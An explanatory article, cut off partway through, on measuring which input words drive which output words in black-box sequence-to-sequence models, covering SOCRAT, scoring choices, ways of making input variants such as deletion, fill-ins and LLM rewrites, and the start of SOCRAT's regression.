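# Finding which input words drive which output words in a sequence-to-sequence model by querying it with altered inputs

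## The question, the kinds of access and the quantity to measure

A sequence-to-sequence model takes one sequence of words and produces another. The classic example is machine translation, which might turn an English sentence into a French one. Dialogue systems, summarisers and the large language models behind chat products also work this way. People who use such a system, or are responsible for it, sometimes need to know which part of the input led to a particular word in the output. For example, if a system translates "the nurse" as a woman and "the doctor" as a man, it helps to know how much else in the French sentence depends on each English noun.

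Often the model is a black box, so people can send it a text and read the output but can't see its internal workings. To find out which input words drive which output words, they can send the same sentence many times with a word changed or missing and see how the output changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, turned this idea into a full procedure for text-to-text systems called SOCRAT, short for structured-output causal rationalizer.

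### How the output comes about

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, set out the basic design. A first neural network reads the input sentence and condenses it into a list of numbers, and a second network writes the output from that list, one word at a time. At each step the second network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary (80,000 French words in their English-to-French system). The system settles on one of them, and that word joins the material from which the network computes the next set of probabilities. A special end symbol counts as a word too, so the output can have any length. For an input x, the probability of a whole output y₁ … yₘ is then a product with one factor per word:

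P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Each output word depends on the input and on the output words before it. An input word can therefore affect an output word directly or through earlier output words. Much of the difficulty in measuring influence comes from the indirect effect.

The networks have changed since 2014, but the loop is the same. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, still give it as the standard scheme for machine translation, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it for large language models, which also take their own output as input for the next step. These systems work in tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a Google translation system splits "feud" into "fe" and "ud". An explanation can rejoin the fragments, so it is simpler to speak of words.

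Models can choose their output words in different ways. Sutskever and colleagues looked for the most probable whole translation with a beam search, which keeps a few partial translations, extends each by every possible word and discards all but the best. Language models commonly draw the next word at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less predictable. Dobriban (2025) notes in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* that setting the temperature to zero can make a language model's output deterministic. At other settings the same input can give different outputs, so if the output changes after a word in the input is altered, the random draw may be the cause.

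### What a query returns

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on the kind of access they have. With text-only access, a query returns only the output text. With probability access, it also returns the probability the model assigns to given output words. Full access includes the weights, the intermediate values the network computes, and the gradients, which measure how a tiny change in one number would alter the result.

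These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but sources define grey-box differently. Dobriban uses it for access that returns some extra information with the output, such as its probability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also count log-probabilities as grey-box, along with some internal values of the network. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the access of a company that deploys somebody else's model and holds the logs, prompts and tool-call records, but not the weights. Such a company might have no probabilities, so it is safer to state what a query returns than to rely on the label.

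Outsiders often have only text access to a model. Dobriban notes that the most powerful models run on their providers' machines and that outsiders can only query them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. SOCRAT needs only text access, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could apply it to three English-to-German translators, one of them human.

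Interfaces differ in how many probabilities they return, and some return too few to be useful. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, assume an interface that gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position, because an altered input can make the original output very improbable. An interface that lists only the few most likely candidates may then omit the words being studied. Providers have some reason to limit access to these numbers. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use log-probabilities to infer facts about a model's size and architecture.

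### One input, one output, many pairs of words

This kind of method gives a local explanation, which explains one output in terms of one input rather than the model's behavior in general. For example, "nurse" may well determine the form of the French adjective in the translation of "The nurse is charming", but it should not affect the adjective in "The nurse met a charming man", where the adjective has to agree with "man".

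Translation researchers already had a more general tool, the alignment model, which learns which words correspond to which from large collections of translated sentences. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola object that it needs a lot of parallel text, may have been trained on little that resembles the sentence in question, and may misrepresent the particular system being explained. They grant that an alignment model trained only on altered versions of the one sentence, paired with the system's own outputs, would be closer to their method.

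Explaining single predictions by altering the input also predates 2017. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which approximates any classifier or regressor near one input with a simpler model that people can read. But a classifier returns a label or a number. A spam filter, for example, returns one probability of spam, and the explanation is a list with one weight for each input word. A translation has no such number to explain, and although one could treat every possible output as a class, a vocabulary of 80,000 words allows about 4 × 10¹⁹ four-word outputs.

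Another option is to treat each position in the output as a separate classification. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, found that this makes comparisons between output words unfair. Suppose an altered input cuts the probability of one word from 0.90 to 0.45 and that of another from 0.10 to 0.01. The first drop is far larger in absolute terms, but only because that word started higher; the second word has fallen to a tenth of its original probability. Tuan and colleagues therefore measure each word's new probability relative to its original one.

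Whatever the scale, the answer has to be a table with a row for each input word, a column for each output word, and a dependency score in each cell that estimates how strongly that input word affects that output word. Four input words and four output words give 16 scores. A 20-word sentence with a 25-word translation gives 500, which is more than most people can read. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treat the table as a graph, with weighted lines joining input words to output words, and look for clusters in it.

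The procedure has five steps. The analyst first makes variants, which are altered versions of the input, and records which of the original words each one still contains. The analyst then sends every variant to the model and records the outputs (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used 100 variants per sentence for translation). The third step is to estimate the dependency scores from these pairs, each with a margin of uncertainty, because some words will have appeared or disappeared in only a few variants. The analyst then groups the input and output words that belong together, so that a reader gets a few clusters instead of hundreds of numbers. The last step is to test the result, for example by checking that altering the highest-scoring words changes the output more than altering the others does.

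### Three things one can record

All this leaves open what exactly to write down about each output, and the choice changes the answer.

For each variant of the input, SOCRAT has the model freely generate a new output and records whether each word of the original output appears in it. The score is based on the probability that a word occurs given the variant, so text-only access is enough. The measure is crude in that it ignores word position and counts near misses as absences. If "charmant" or a synonym replaces "charmante", the record is the same as if the adjective had been dropped.

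The alternative is fixed-output scoring, which keeps a single output text and measures the probability the model assigns to it for each variant of the input. Machine-learning papers call the technique teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, one joins the query and a prescribed answer and runs the model over both in a single pass. Each word's score then depends on the query and the earlier words of the prescribed answer, not on words the model has generated. This kind of scoring has been used since the early sequence-to-sequence models. Sutskever and colleagues had their network score 1,000 candidate translations per sentence from an older system. Re-ranking the candidates by these scores raised the older system's result from 33.3 to 36.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

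For a whole output one needs to combine the probabilities of its words. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up their logarithms. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the average, which for a variant x̃ and an original output of m words is

(1/m) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Since m is the same for every variant, ranking the input words by the sum or the average gives the same order. Keeping the terms separate gives each output word its own column, which reproduces the table.

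The main advantage of fixed-output scoring is that it removes the randomness of sampling. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses it for this reason, but acknowledges that the method measures changes in the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed answer, not changes in the text it would generate. Tuan and colleagues make a related argument for dialogue. They score a human reply because a generated one is only a single sample and accumulates errors as it gets longer.

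That raises the question of whose text to fix. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the model's own original output, which seems the natural choice when the aim is to explain that output. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice matters. It studies models that generate text over a series of steps in which the whole passage can change, and compares attributions for a fixed reference sentence with attributions for the text the model was generating. The overall pattern across the context was similar, but the magnitudes differed, and the link between reliance on context and the quality of the result was far stronger with the reference sentence. The paper's hypothesis is that this is partly an artefact, because the reference receives a stronger signal anyway when the model's text happens to be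 close to it. These are gradient measurements on a different type of model, so for translation models they are only a reason for caution.

The third option is to compare whole texts. The model generates freely, and an output score measures how close the new output is to the original. This also works with text-only access, and it can tolerate synonyms if the score reflects meaning. But it gives only one number per variant, so the table reduces to a single list of weights for the input words, as for a classifier.

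### One changed word

A translation system turns "The nurse is charming" into "L'infirmière est charmante". The English does not indicate whether the nurse is a man or a woman, but Jurafsky and Martin note that a translation into French has to specify this because French marks gender on adjectives. Here the system used the feminine noun, and the adjective agrees with it.

If we replace "nurse" with "doctor" and let the translator generate freely, it will probably write "Le médecin est charmant". The noun changes and the adjective loses its feminine ending, so only "est" remains of the four words in the original output. In the record of presence, "charmante" changes from present to absent, which counts as evidence that it depends on "nurse".

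Fixed-output scoring keeps the output "L'infirmière est charmante" and computes its probability as a translation of "The doctor is charming". The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern one would expect.

| Output word, given the words before it | Probability with "nurse" | Probability with "doctor" | Change in natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L' | 0.98 | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| infirmière | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.89 |
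| est | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| charmante | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

The whole output has become nearly a thousand times less probable, so the method does detect the change, but almost all of the drop falls on the article and the noun. When the model scores "charmante", the preceding text is "L'infirmière est", and after a feminine noun the feminine adjective is the obvious continuation, regardless of the English input. Someone who looked only at the last row would conclude that the adjective's ending has almost nothing to do with "nurse".

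A little more arithmetic shows where the difference comes from. In free generation the chance of getting "charmante" is a sum over the possible openings of the sentence:

P(charmante | x̃) = Σ P(opening | x̃) × P(charmante | x̃, opening)

Suppose the translator opens with a feminine noun 88% of the time with "nurse" and 10% of the time with "doctor", and otherwise opens with a masculine noun. After a feminine noun, "charmante" has a probability of 0.90 with "nurse" and 0.88 with "doctor". After a masculine noun, its probability is 0.01 with either word. The overall probability of "charmante" is then 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.01, or about 0.79, with "nurse", and 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 0.10, with "doctor". Nearly all of this drop comes from the change in how often the translator opens with a feminine noun. Fixed-output scoring holds the opening fixed, so it measures only the drop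 from 0.90 to 0.88.

So free generation measures the total effect of an input word on an output word, including any effect that passes through earlier output words. Fixed-output scoring measures only the direct effect. The table still records the indirect influence, but under the noun instead of the adjective.

One has to measure how little the probability of "charmante" would change in a real system. The network still receives "doctor" as input at every step, and if its training data tied doctors strongly to masculine adjectives, the direct effect could be larger than 0.02. The model would also hardly ever begin a translation of "The doctor is charming" with "L'infirmière est", so the score describes its behaviour in a situation that would rarely occur.

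In a similar real case, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used free generation on Microsoft's Azure translation service and found a strong dependency between "charming" and "danseuse", the feminine word for "dancer", that no grammar rule explains. In the French, "cette" comes before "danseuse" and is already feminine, so fixed-output scoring would probably have shown much of the effect of "charming" on the gender at "cette" and made the link between "charming" and "danseuse" look weaker.

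There is some evidence that the choice of quantity affects the explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed explanations once from the probability of the fixed original output and once from a score that compares freely generated text with the original. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, where 1 means the same pattern, was about 0.61 for a small model that summarises news articles and 0.78 for a model that answers questions about a passage. The two explanations are therefore related but not interchangeable. The second measurement lets the model generate new text and also uses a separate scoring model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the input's influence through earlier output words.

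Free generation shows what the translation would have been if the sentence had contained "doctor" instead of "nurse", and it is the only one of the two measures available under text-only access. Fixed-output scoring suits the narrower question of whether the model, having already written "L'infirmière est", still uses the word "nurse" when it chooses the adjective.

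## Making variants of the input

To learn what "nurse" contributes to the French translation of "The nurse is charming", an analyst needs some variants without "nurse". If "nurse" and "charming" always disappear together, the analyst can measure only their joint effect. A variant such as "The is charming" is unlike almost anything in the translator's training data, so the translation may be strange for that reason alone. A good set of variants therefore leaves out every word some of the time, leaves out different words at different times, and still resembles the text the system normally receives, although these aims conflict in practice.

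The analyst records each variant by presence coding, a row of ones and zeros showing which of the original words it still contains. "The doctor is charming", "The is charming" and "The volcano is charming" are all coded 1 0 1 1, because each lacks the original's second word and the code doesn't record what replaced it. How the model responds to variants with this code depends on the variant distribution, the rule by which the analyst draws variants, so a dependency score always describes the model's behaviour under one such rule.

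### Deleting words

The easiest rule is to delete words at random. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still gives this as the usual way to apply LIME to text, and notes that LIME's results are known to vary between repeated runs. The main advantage of deletion is that the analyst can control how often each word disappears, independently of the others, because the analyst draws the ones and zeros first and then makes the text from them. Deletion also needs no second model and works in any language. Replacing the word with a placeholder instead preserves the positions of the other words, but the system has to be able to interpret the placeholder, and a commercial translator may copy it into the output.

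The main objection to deletion is that the model may be reacting to how odd the altered input is. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma, which carries no sentiment, with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890. They argue that this happens because neural networks tend to be less confident about inputs unlike their training data, so erasing an unimportant token makes it look important.

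Replacing the comma did change this model's output, so one could say the drop is real whatever caused it. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this but argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. The model has learned nothing about inputs unlike its training data, so its output on them depends largely on factors such as its random initial weights. Their example is a classifier that learned the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Explaining any of its predictions by masking requires comparing its output for the word with its output for a lone mask token. The mask token never occurred in training, so every explanation depends on an output that the data did not determine.

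The harm done by the oddity of altered inputs depends on how many words are deleted. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted single words from the inputs of three classifiers, which judged film reviews, pairs of sentences, and answers to questions about a passage. Accuracy fell by 3.5, 4.9 and 1.1 points. When about half of the words were removed, as in LIME's usual sampling, the same classifiers lost 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points. Some of the larger drop must be due to lost information, because a review without the word "great" is harder to classify. The figures are therefore upper limits on the harm done by oddity, and these limits are low for single deletions.

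Generative models can fail more visibly with altered inputs. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) removed every word except "the" from GPT-2's context and kept that word's original position number. Unless that position was the first in the sequence, the model's most probable next word was another "the".

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words, using classifiers based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and took the drop in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered input was to the model. Inserting the mask token and blocking the network's attention to the removed words worked best. Plain deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention, and setting the words' internal vectors to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Surprisingly, the method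 that produces the most natural text, averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words, was regularly more than 10 points behind the best. But accuracy is an imperfect measure here, because a fluent replacement can turn a positive review into a negative one, and the classifier is then right to change its answer.

Blocking attention and editing vectors require access to the network's internals. An analyst who can only query the model can delete input words or replace them with a placeholder or other words.

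### Swapping words

Replacing "nurse" with "doctor" keeps the sentence grammatical and the same length, and the analyst still chooses which word changes, but the result measures a contrast between two words. "The midwife is charming" would probably keep the feminine adjective and "The doctor is charming" would probably lose it, yet presence coding records both as the absence of "nurse". Drawing replacements from a pool averages over such contrasts, but the average depends on the pool. Words similar to the original may preserve the property that matters, while distant words make the sentence nonsensical again. Sometimes the domain supplies a pool, as when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained a pronunciation dictionary by using similarly spelled dictionary words as variants.

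A fluent swap can still change the output for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *perturber* (2026), which describes a catalogue of 68 text alterations, points out that an edit can preserve the meaning for a human reader and still make the token sequence less like what the model was trained on. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that if harmless rewordings change the output about as much as the edit under study, researchers cannot attribute the effect to that edit.

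This suggests two sets of controls. The first is the unchanged sentence, sent several times to measure how much the output varies by chance. *perturber* includes the unchanged text as a reference condition. The second is a set of harmless edits, such as replacing "'s" with "is", to measure how much the model reacts to any edit. If "charmante" disappears as often after harmless edits as after swaps of "nurse", there is no reason to attribute "charmante" to "nurse".

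### SOCRAT's autoencoder

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted variants close in meaning to the original but different in wording and word order. They converted the whole sentence into a numerical code, altered the code, and turned it back into text, rather than editing the words directly.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder network, which tries to rebuild the sentence from that code. In an ordinary autoencoder, a small change to the code can produce a completely different sentence, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola expected it to fail at making variants of the input. They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder returns a mean μ and a variance σ for each number in the code. During training, the decoder rebuilds the sentence from a random draw around the mean, which makes nearby codes more likely to produce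 similar sentences. A penalty on codes far from a standard bell curve keeps the codes that lie between those of known sentences usable.

To make variants of a sentence x, the method

1. encodes x once, which gives μ and σ;
2. draws a code z̃ from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance ασ;
3. decodes z̃ into a new sentence x̃, and repeats the draw and the decoding until there are enough variants.

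For the k-th number in the code, the draw is

z̃ₖ = μₖ + √(α σₖ) × εₖ

where εₖ is standard normal noise. The factor α sets how far the variants stray. It multiplies the variance, so a fourfold α doubles the typical distance from the mean. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola sampled at several values to get a mixture of close and distant variants.

The encoder and decoder each had three layers of gated recurrent units, which process a sentence word by word, with internal states of 500 numbers. Three stacked variational layers connected them, and the codes had 400 numbers. The autoencoder was trained on 10 million English sentences from WMT14, a standard translation collection, so that the variants would resemble the text the translation systems had trained on. It needed no translations because it only has to reproduce its input.

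Such models are hard to train on text, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the noise and the penalty gradually. In the first of 50 passes through the data, the decoder worked directly from the means, without noise or penalty. They began to raise the noise in the second pass and the penalty in the eighth, and stopped raising the penalty once performance on held-out text had worsened by more than a set amount.

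They published 15 variants of "Students said they looked forward to his class" in order of increasing α, but did not give the α values. The table shows six of these variants with their presence codes. Each digit in a code stands for one of the eight original words, in order.

| Place in the series | Variant | Presence code | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Students said they looked forward to his history | 11111110 | 7 |
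| 5 | Students know they looked forward to his meal | 10111110 | 6 |
| 6 | Students said they can go to that class | 11100101 | 5 |
| 10 | Students said they tried thanks to the class | 11100101 | 5 |
| 12 | Students said attended navigate to work as deep | 11000100 | 3 |
| 15 | What said they can miss them as too | 01100000 | 2 |

At low α a single word changes and the sentence stays readable, though "looked forward to his history" is already slightly off. By the end of the series the text is as broken as anything deletion produces. The sixth and tenth variants have the same code even though only one is good English, so they are identical inputs to the statistical model that fits the dependency scores.

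The 15 variants show another weakness. "Forward" is missing from nine and "class" from eight, but "they" is missing from only one, so there is hardly any evidence about what "they" does. "Looked" is missing only when "forward" is too, and the correlation of 0.67 between their absences makes their effects harder to separate. These 15 samples were chosen as an illustration, whereas an actual experiment uses 100 variants. Still, the problem follows from the design, because the autoencoder picks the words that change and the analyst can only adjust α.

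### Filling the gaps with a masked language model

Masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa give the analyst some of the control of deletion but produce more natural text. They are trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so the analyst can choose which words to hide and let the model fill the gaps.

Kim and colleagues used BERT to average over replacements. They put every plausible word w into the gap, ask the classifier about each resulting sentence, and weight the answers by BERT's probability for w:

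P(class | x without word i) = Σ P(w | the other words) × P(class | x with w in place i)

In the comma example, "clearly not great fun" gets a positive probability of only 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of 0.002 in that position, so this phrase barely changes the average. Over 500 explanations, the scores of neutral words averaged 0.053 with this method and 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. The replacements have to suit the domain. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007.

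Even after dropping very improbable replacements, Kim and colleagues needed an average of 791 per word, which would mean about 16,000 queries for a 20-word sentence. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions with the ten most probable replacements for each word, or 200 queries for the same sentence.

Unfortunately, a good fill-in model often puts back the word that the analyst took out. Let p be the probability it gives to the original word, f(x) the classifier's result for the original sentence and f̄ the average result for the other candidates. The drop is then

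f(x) − [p × f(x) + (1 − p) × f̄] = (1 − p) × (f(x) − f̄)

The more predictable a word is, the closer its score is to zero, regardless of how the classifier uses it. Pham and colleagues give the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", where BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. Removing "hot" therefore cannot lower the classifier's probability by more than 0.0003. Kim and colleagues compare log-odds instead of probabilities, but their score also approaches zero as BERT's probability for the original word approaches one. When Pham and colleagues scrambled the classifier's final layer three times, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time.

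Across the three datasets, BERT correctly predicted the missing word 49%, 60% and 65% of the time. If an analyst fills each gap with BERT's most probable word but records the original word as absent even when BERT has restored it, about half of the recorded absences are false and the estimated effect shrinks by about half. If the analyst instead records the words that actually appear in the text, predictable words are almost never absent. The same problem may partly explain the low score for neutral words in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because punctuation and function words are easy to predict.

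Excluding the original word from the candidates does not help much. Pham and colleagues note that when BERT is nearly certain of a word, all the alternatives are implausible, and the text becomes unnatural again. They suggest removing whole phrases, such as "hot air balloons", rather than single words.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence that replacing a single word with a fill-in works better than deleting it. The words that deletion identified as important matched human highlights more closely on all three datasets. When they retrained a classifier without the words that each method ranked highest, deletion did as well as the fill-ins or slightly better. With LIME, which removes many words at once, BERT's fill-ins gave a small but consistent improvement on the retraining test and none against human highlights. These results are all for classifiers, but they fit the accuracy figures above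 in that natural replacements help more when a variant changes much of the sentence.

#### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, apply fill-ins to models that generate text. Their method explains one output word at a time, so it produces one column of the table of dependency scores. It needs probability access. It starts from random importance scores and then repeats a simple step. It picks 30% of the context at random, replaces those tokens with RoBERTa's predictions, and measures how far the probability of the output word falls. If it falls by Δp, the replaced tokens gain

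ln((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp))

on a logarithmic scale and the others lose the same amount. A drop from 0.60 to 0.20, for example, gives Δp = 0.40 and a change of 0.85 in each direction. Over many random choices the tokens that matter rise to the top. The method stops when RoBERTa's words can replace the least important 70% of the context and the output word is still among the model's three most probable candidates.

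Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six open models of up to about 6.7 billion parameters. For each method, they blanked out part of each token's internal vector, blanking out more for tokens the method ranked as more important, and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved. For a second measure, they blanked out the unimportant tokens instead. ReAGent had the best result in 17 of 18 comparisons averaged over tasks or over models, but in only somewhat more than half of the individual combinations of model and task.

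They also tried two kinds of replacement that take less computation to produce: random words, and random words of the same part of speech. With RoBERTa's predictions, the method needed 108 to 364 steps on average, depending on the model. It needed 1,554 to 2,810 with words of the same part of speech and 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. Runs were limited to 5,000 steps, so many of those with random words presumably never met the stopping rule.

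Zhao and Shan conclude that the alternatives to RoBERTa perform poorly, but their figures support this only for speed, where RoBERTa needs far fewer queries. The figures leave open whether its explanations are better. When Zhao and Shan blanked out the important tokens, random replacement had the best score on all six models. On the second measure, RoBERTa was best on only one. RoBERTa may be faster because its plausible fill-ins can restore much of what they replace, which makes it easier for the output word to stay among the top three. Since the quality measure blanks out parts of vectors, it may also give higher scores to explanations derived from equally unnatural inputs.

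### Rewriting with a large language model

Large language models can write fluent variants on request, which has largely removed the need to train an autoencoder. The difficulty now is limiting what they change. LLiMe (2025) lets the language model paraphrase freely. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that a paraphrase changes vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so one cannot attribute the effect to a single word with any statistical model.

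Like deletion, their own method first draws a row of ones and zeros. It then asks the language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments) for a single text that keeps the words marked 1 verbatim and has new words in the other places. Half of the 20 variants per text are meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to flip it. For the flips, the prompt forbids synonyms of important words, because language models otherwise tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when the task calls for "great".

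Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts by checking how well its word scores matched human highlights, using a measure on which a random ranking scores 0.5. The method scored 0.681 on film reviews and 0.598 on ungrammatical sentences, while LLiMe scored 0.439 and 0.391 respectively. LLiMe did worse than chance on both, so the large gains partly reflect a weak baseline. Human highlights also show which words people find important, and these may not be the words the classifier used.

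The rule of fixing the code first and keeping the remaining words verbatim also works for translation, but the instruction to flip the label doesn't, since a translation has no label. That instruction is questionable even for classifiers, because the method preferentially masks words that already seem important and then requests replacements that change the result, which builds a prior guess about the answer into the variants.

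Variants can also stay too close to the original input. *LAMP* (2025) has a language model rewrite a prompt while preserving its vocabulary, structure and meaning, and checks by cosine similarity that the new text is close to the old. That suits LAMP's aim of taking small steps around one input, but an analyst who needs some words to be absent would learn little from rewrites that keep them all. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that language models wrote the most natural variants but often failed to change the classifier's output. This is a failure when the goal is to find a minimal edit that flips the decision, as theirs was, but an unchanged output is useful evidence for estimating dependency scores, as long as the input changed.

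Language models also sometimes return duplicates, so *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) requested ten rewrites at each of five levels, from typing errors to rambling paraphrases, and kept five distinct ones.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Another option is to train the model on unnatural variants so that it handles them better. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, keeping only 5% to 50% of its words. Compared with ordinary classifiers, the resulting classifiers were an average of 0.7 points less accurate on normal text but up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words. The choice of removal method also no longer made much difference.

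Vafa and colleagues also trained models that generate text on sequences with random gaps. In one test, each sequence had 17 random binary digits, an equals sign and a final digit that repeated whichever of 0 and 1 was more frequent. Three of the digits aren't enough to determine the answer, but a normally trained model that received only three was too confident in its prediction. A model that had also trained on sequences with gaps gave nearly correct probabilities, and it did just as well on complete sequences. A short round of the same training stopped GPT-2 from repeating "the".

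They needed this because their explanations rely on very incomplete inputs. For each output word, they look for a rationale, the smallest set of earlier words from which the model would still predict it. Checking every set is infeasible, so they start with an empty set and repeatedly add the word that most raises the output word's probability. Suppose the output word is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "hungry" gives "bark" a probability of 0.13 and adding "loud" gives it 0.41, so they add "loud". They stop when the output word is the model's top prediction.

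In a translation test, Vafa and colleagues joined pairs of unrelated German sentences and joined their English translations. A word in one translation should not depend on the other German sentence. Their rationales included an average of 0.12 words from the wrong German sentence, compared with 0.40 for the best of the gradient and attention methods.

The search needs access only to the model's probabilities, but the training needs its weights, which rules it out for a commercial translator. Zhao and Shan also object that after the extra training, the explanation may describe the new model rather than the original. This objection doesn't apply to someone who can train a system this way before release, but an auditor of a finished system has to work with the model as it is.

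### Checks before the first query

The analyst can check the presence codes before querying the model. It is best to compute them from the finished text, because a fill-in model may have restored a word that the analyst removed.

The most important number is how many variants lack each word. With 100 variants, if each word stays with a probability of 90%, it is absent about 10 times on average. This number varies by chance, and in a 20-word sentence the probability is about 70% that at least one word is absent five times or fewer. An analyst who controls the deletions can avoid this by deleting each word from exactly ten variants. Keeping only half of the words would give about 50 absences each, but it would produce the kind of badly broken text on which Pham and colleagues' classifiers lost 16 points or more.

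Short sentences need a lower probability of keeping each word, because otherwise too many variants are identical to the original. At 90%, about 12% of the variants of a 20-word sentence are identical to it, compared with 43% for an eight-word sentence. A four-word sentence like "The nurse is charming" has only 15 possible combinations of words to replace, so it is simpler to go through them all and use several replacements for each.

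The next step is to calculate the correlation between absences for every pair of words. With 100 independent variants, most correlations fall between −0.2 and 0.2 by chance, and a few of the 190 pairs in a 20-word sentence will fall outside that range. A value like the 0.67 for "looked" and "forward" is a reason to draw more variants in which only one of the two is missing, or to treat them as a single phrase. If two words are absent from exactly the same variants, no later calculation can separate their effects. Even when correlations are low, there may be little data on combinations. If each word is kept in 90% of variants, a given pair is absent together only about once in 100.

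The analyst should also compare the length of the variants with that of the original. The autoencoder's 15 samples are seven to nine words long, and the original is eight. Randomly deleting half the words cuts a 20-word input to about 10. A shorter input usually gives a shorter translation, which is more likely to lack any given output word, so every input word seems to have some influence on every output word. Replacing words instead of deleting them avoids most of this false influence. Where deletion is the only option, removing fewer words at a time reduces it.

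## Estimating how strongly each input word affects each output word

Once the translator has processed the variants, the analyst has a presence code for each one and a record of which words of the original output came back. The next step is to turn these pairs into dependency scores. Take "charmante" in the translation of "The nurse is charming". Suppose the analyst makes 40 variants that all keep "The" and "is", with ten for each combination of the other two words. These invented results show how often "charmante" appears:

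| | "charming" present | "charming" absent |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" present | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "nurse" absent | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The simplest way to score the effect of "nurse" on "charmante" is to compare how often "charmante" appears with and without "nurse", ignoring "charming". It appears in the output for 9 of the 20 variants with "nurse" and 3 of the 20 without it, a difference of 0.30. The same calculation for "charming" gives 12 of 20 against 0 of 20, a difference of 0.60. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention this approach, which uses a two-by-two table and a test statistic for each pair of words, but they call it naive.

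Comparing the rates with and without "nurse" works here only because the four combinations are equally common. Suppose instead that 18 variants have both words, 18 have neither, and each word appears alone in only two. If the rate for each combination stays the same, "charmante" would appear in 81% of the variants with "nurse" and 3% of those without it. The difference is now 0.78, although adding "nurse" raises the rate by at most 0.60, with or without "charming". The score for "nurse" now includes much of the effect of "charming", because the two words are usually both present or both absent.

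### SOCRAT's regression

To separate the words, SOCRAT uses all of them at once to predict a single output word. Let φ(x̃) be the presence code of the variant x̃. For each output word yⱼ, SOCRAT fits the logistic regression

P(yⱼ appears in the new output | x̃) = σ(θⱼᵀ φ(x̃)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The regression adds up the scores of the input words still present and converts the total into a probability. The score θᵢⱼ is the amount that input word i adds to the log-odds of output word j, so a score of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. Each output word has its own regression, but they all use the same queries, so a longer output requires no extra queries.

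SOCRAT uses Bayesian regression. The scores have independent normal priors, each with mean α and variance 1/β, or N(α1, (βI)⁻¹) in matrix notation. The results shift and narrow this distribution, and SOCRAT approximates the posterior with another normal distribution. This gives each pair of words a score and an uncertainty.

The equation has no intercept (the constant that normally sets the prediction when every predictor is zero), and the prior mean α is positive. Both features affect how to interpret the scores.

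Without an intercept, the model gives any variant that contains none of the original words a probability of σ(0), or one half, so it predicts "charmante" in half of the translations of completely unrelated sentences. It can predict a lower rate for a variant only by giving a negative score to at least one word in it. If we fit only "nurse" and "charming" to the table above, without a prior, "nurse" gets −0.55 and "charming" gets 0.69. The score for "nurse" is negative even though adding "nurse" raises the rate from 30% to 90%, because only a negative score for "nurse" can bring the prediction below one half for the ten variants that contain "nurse" but not "charming".

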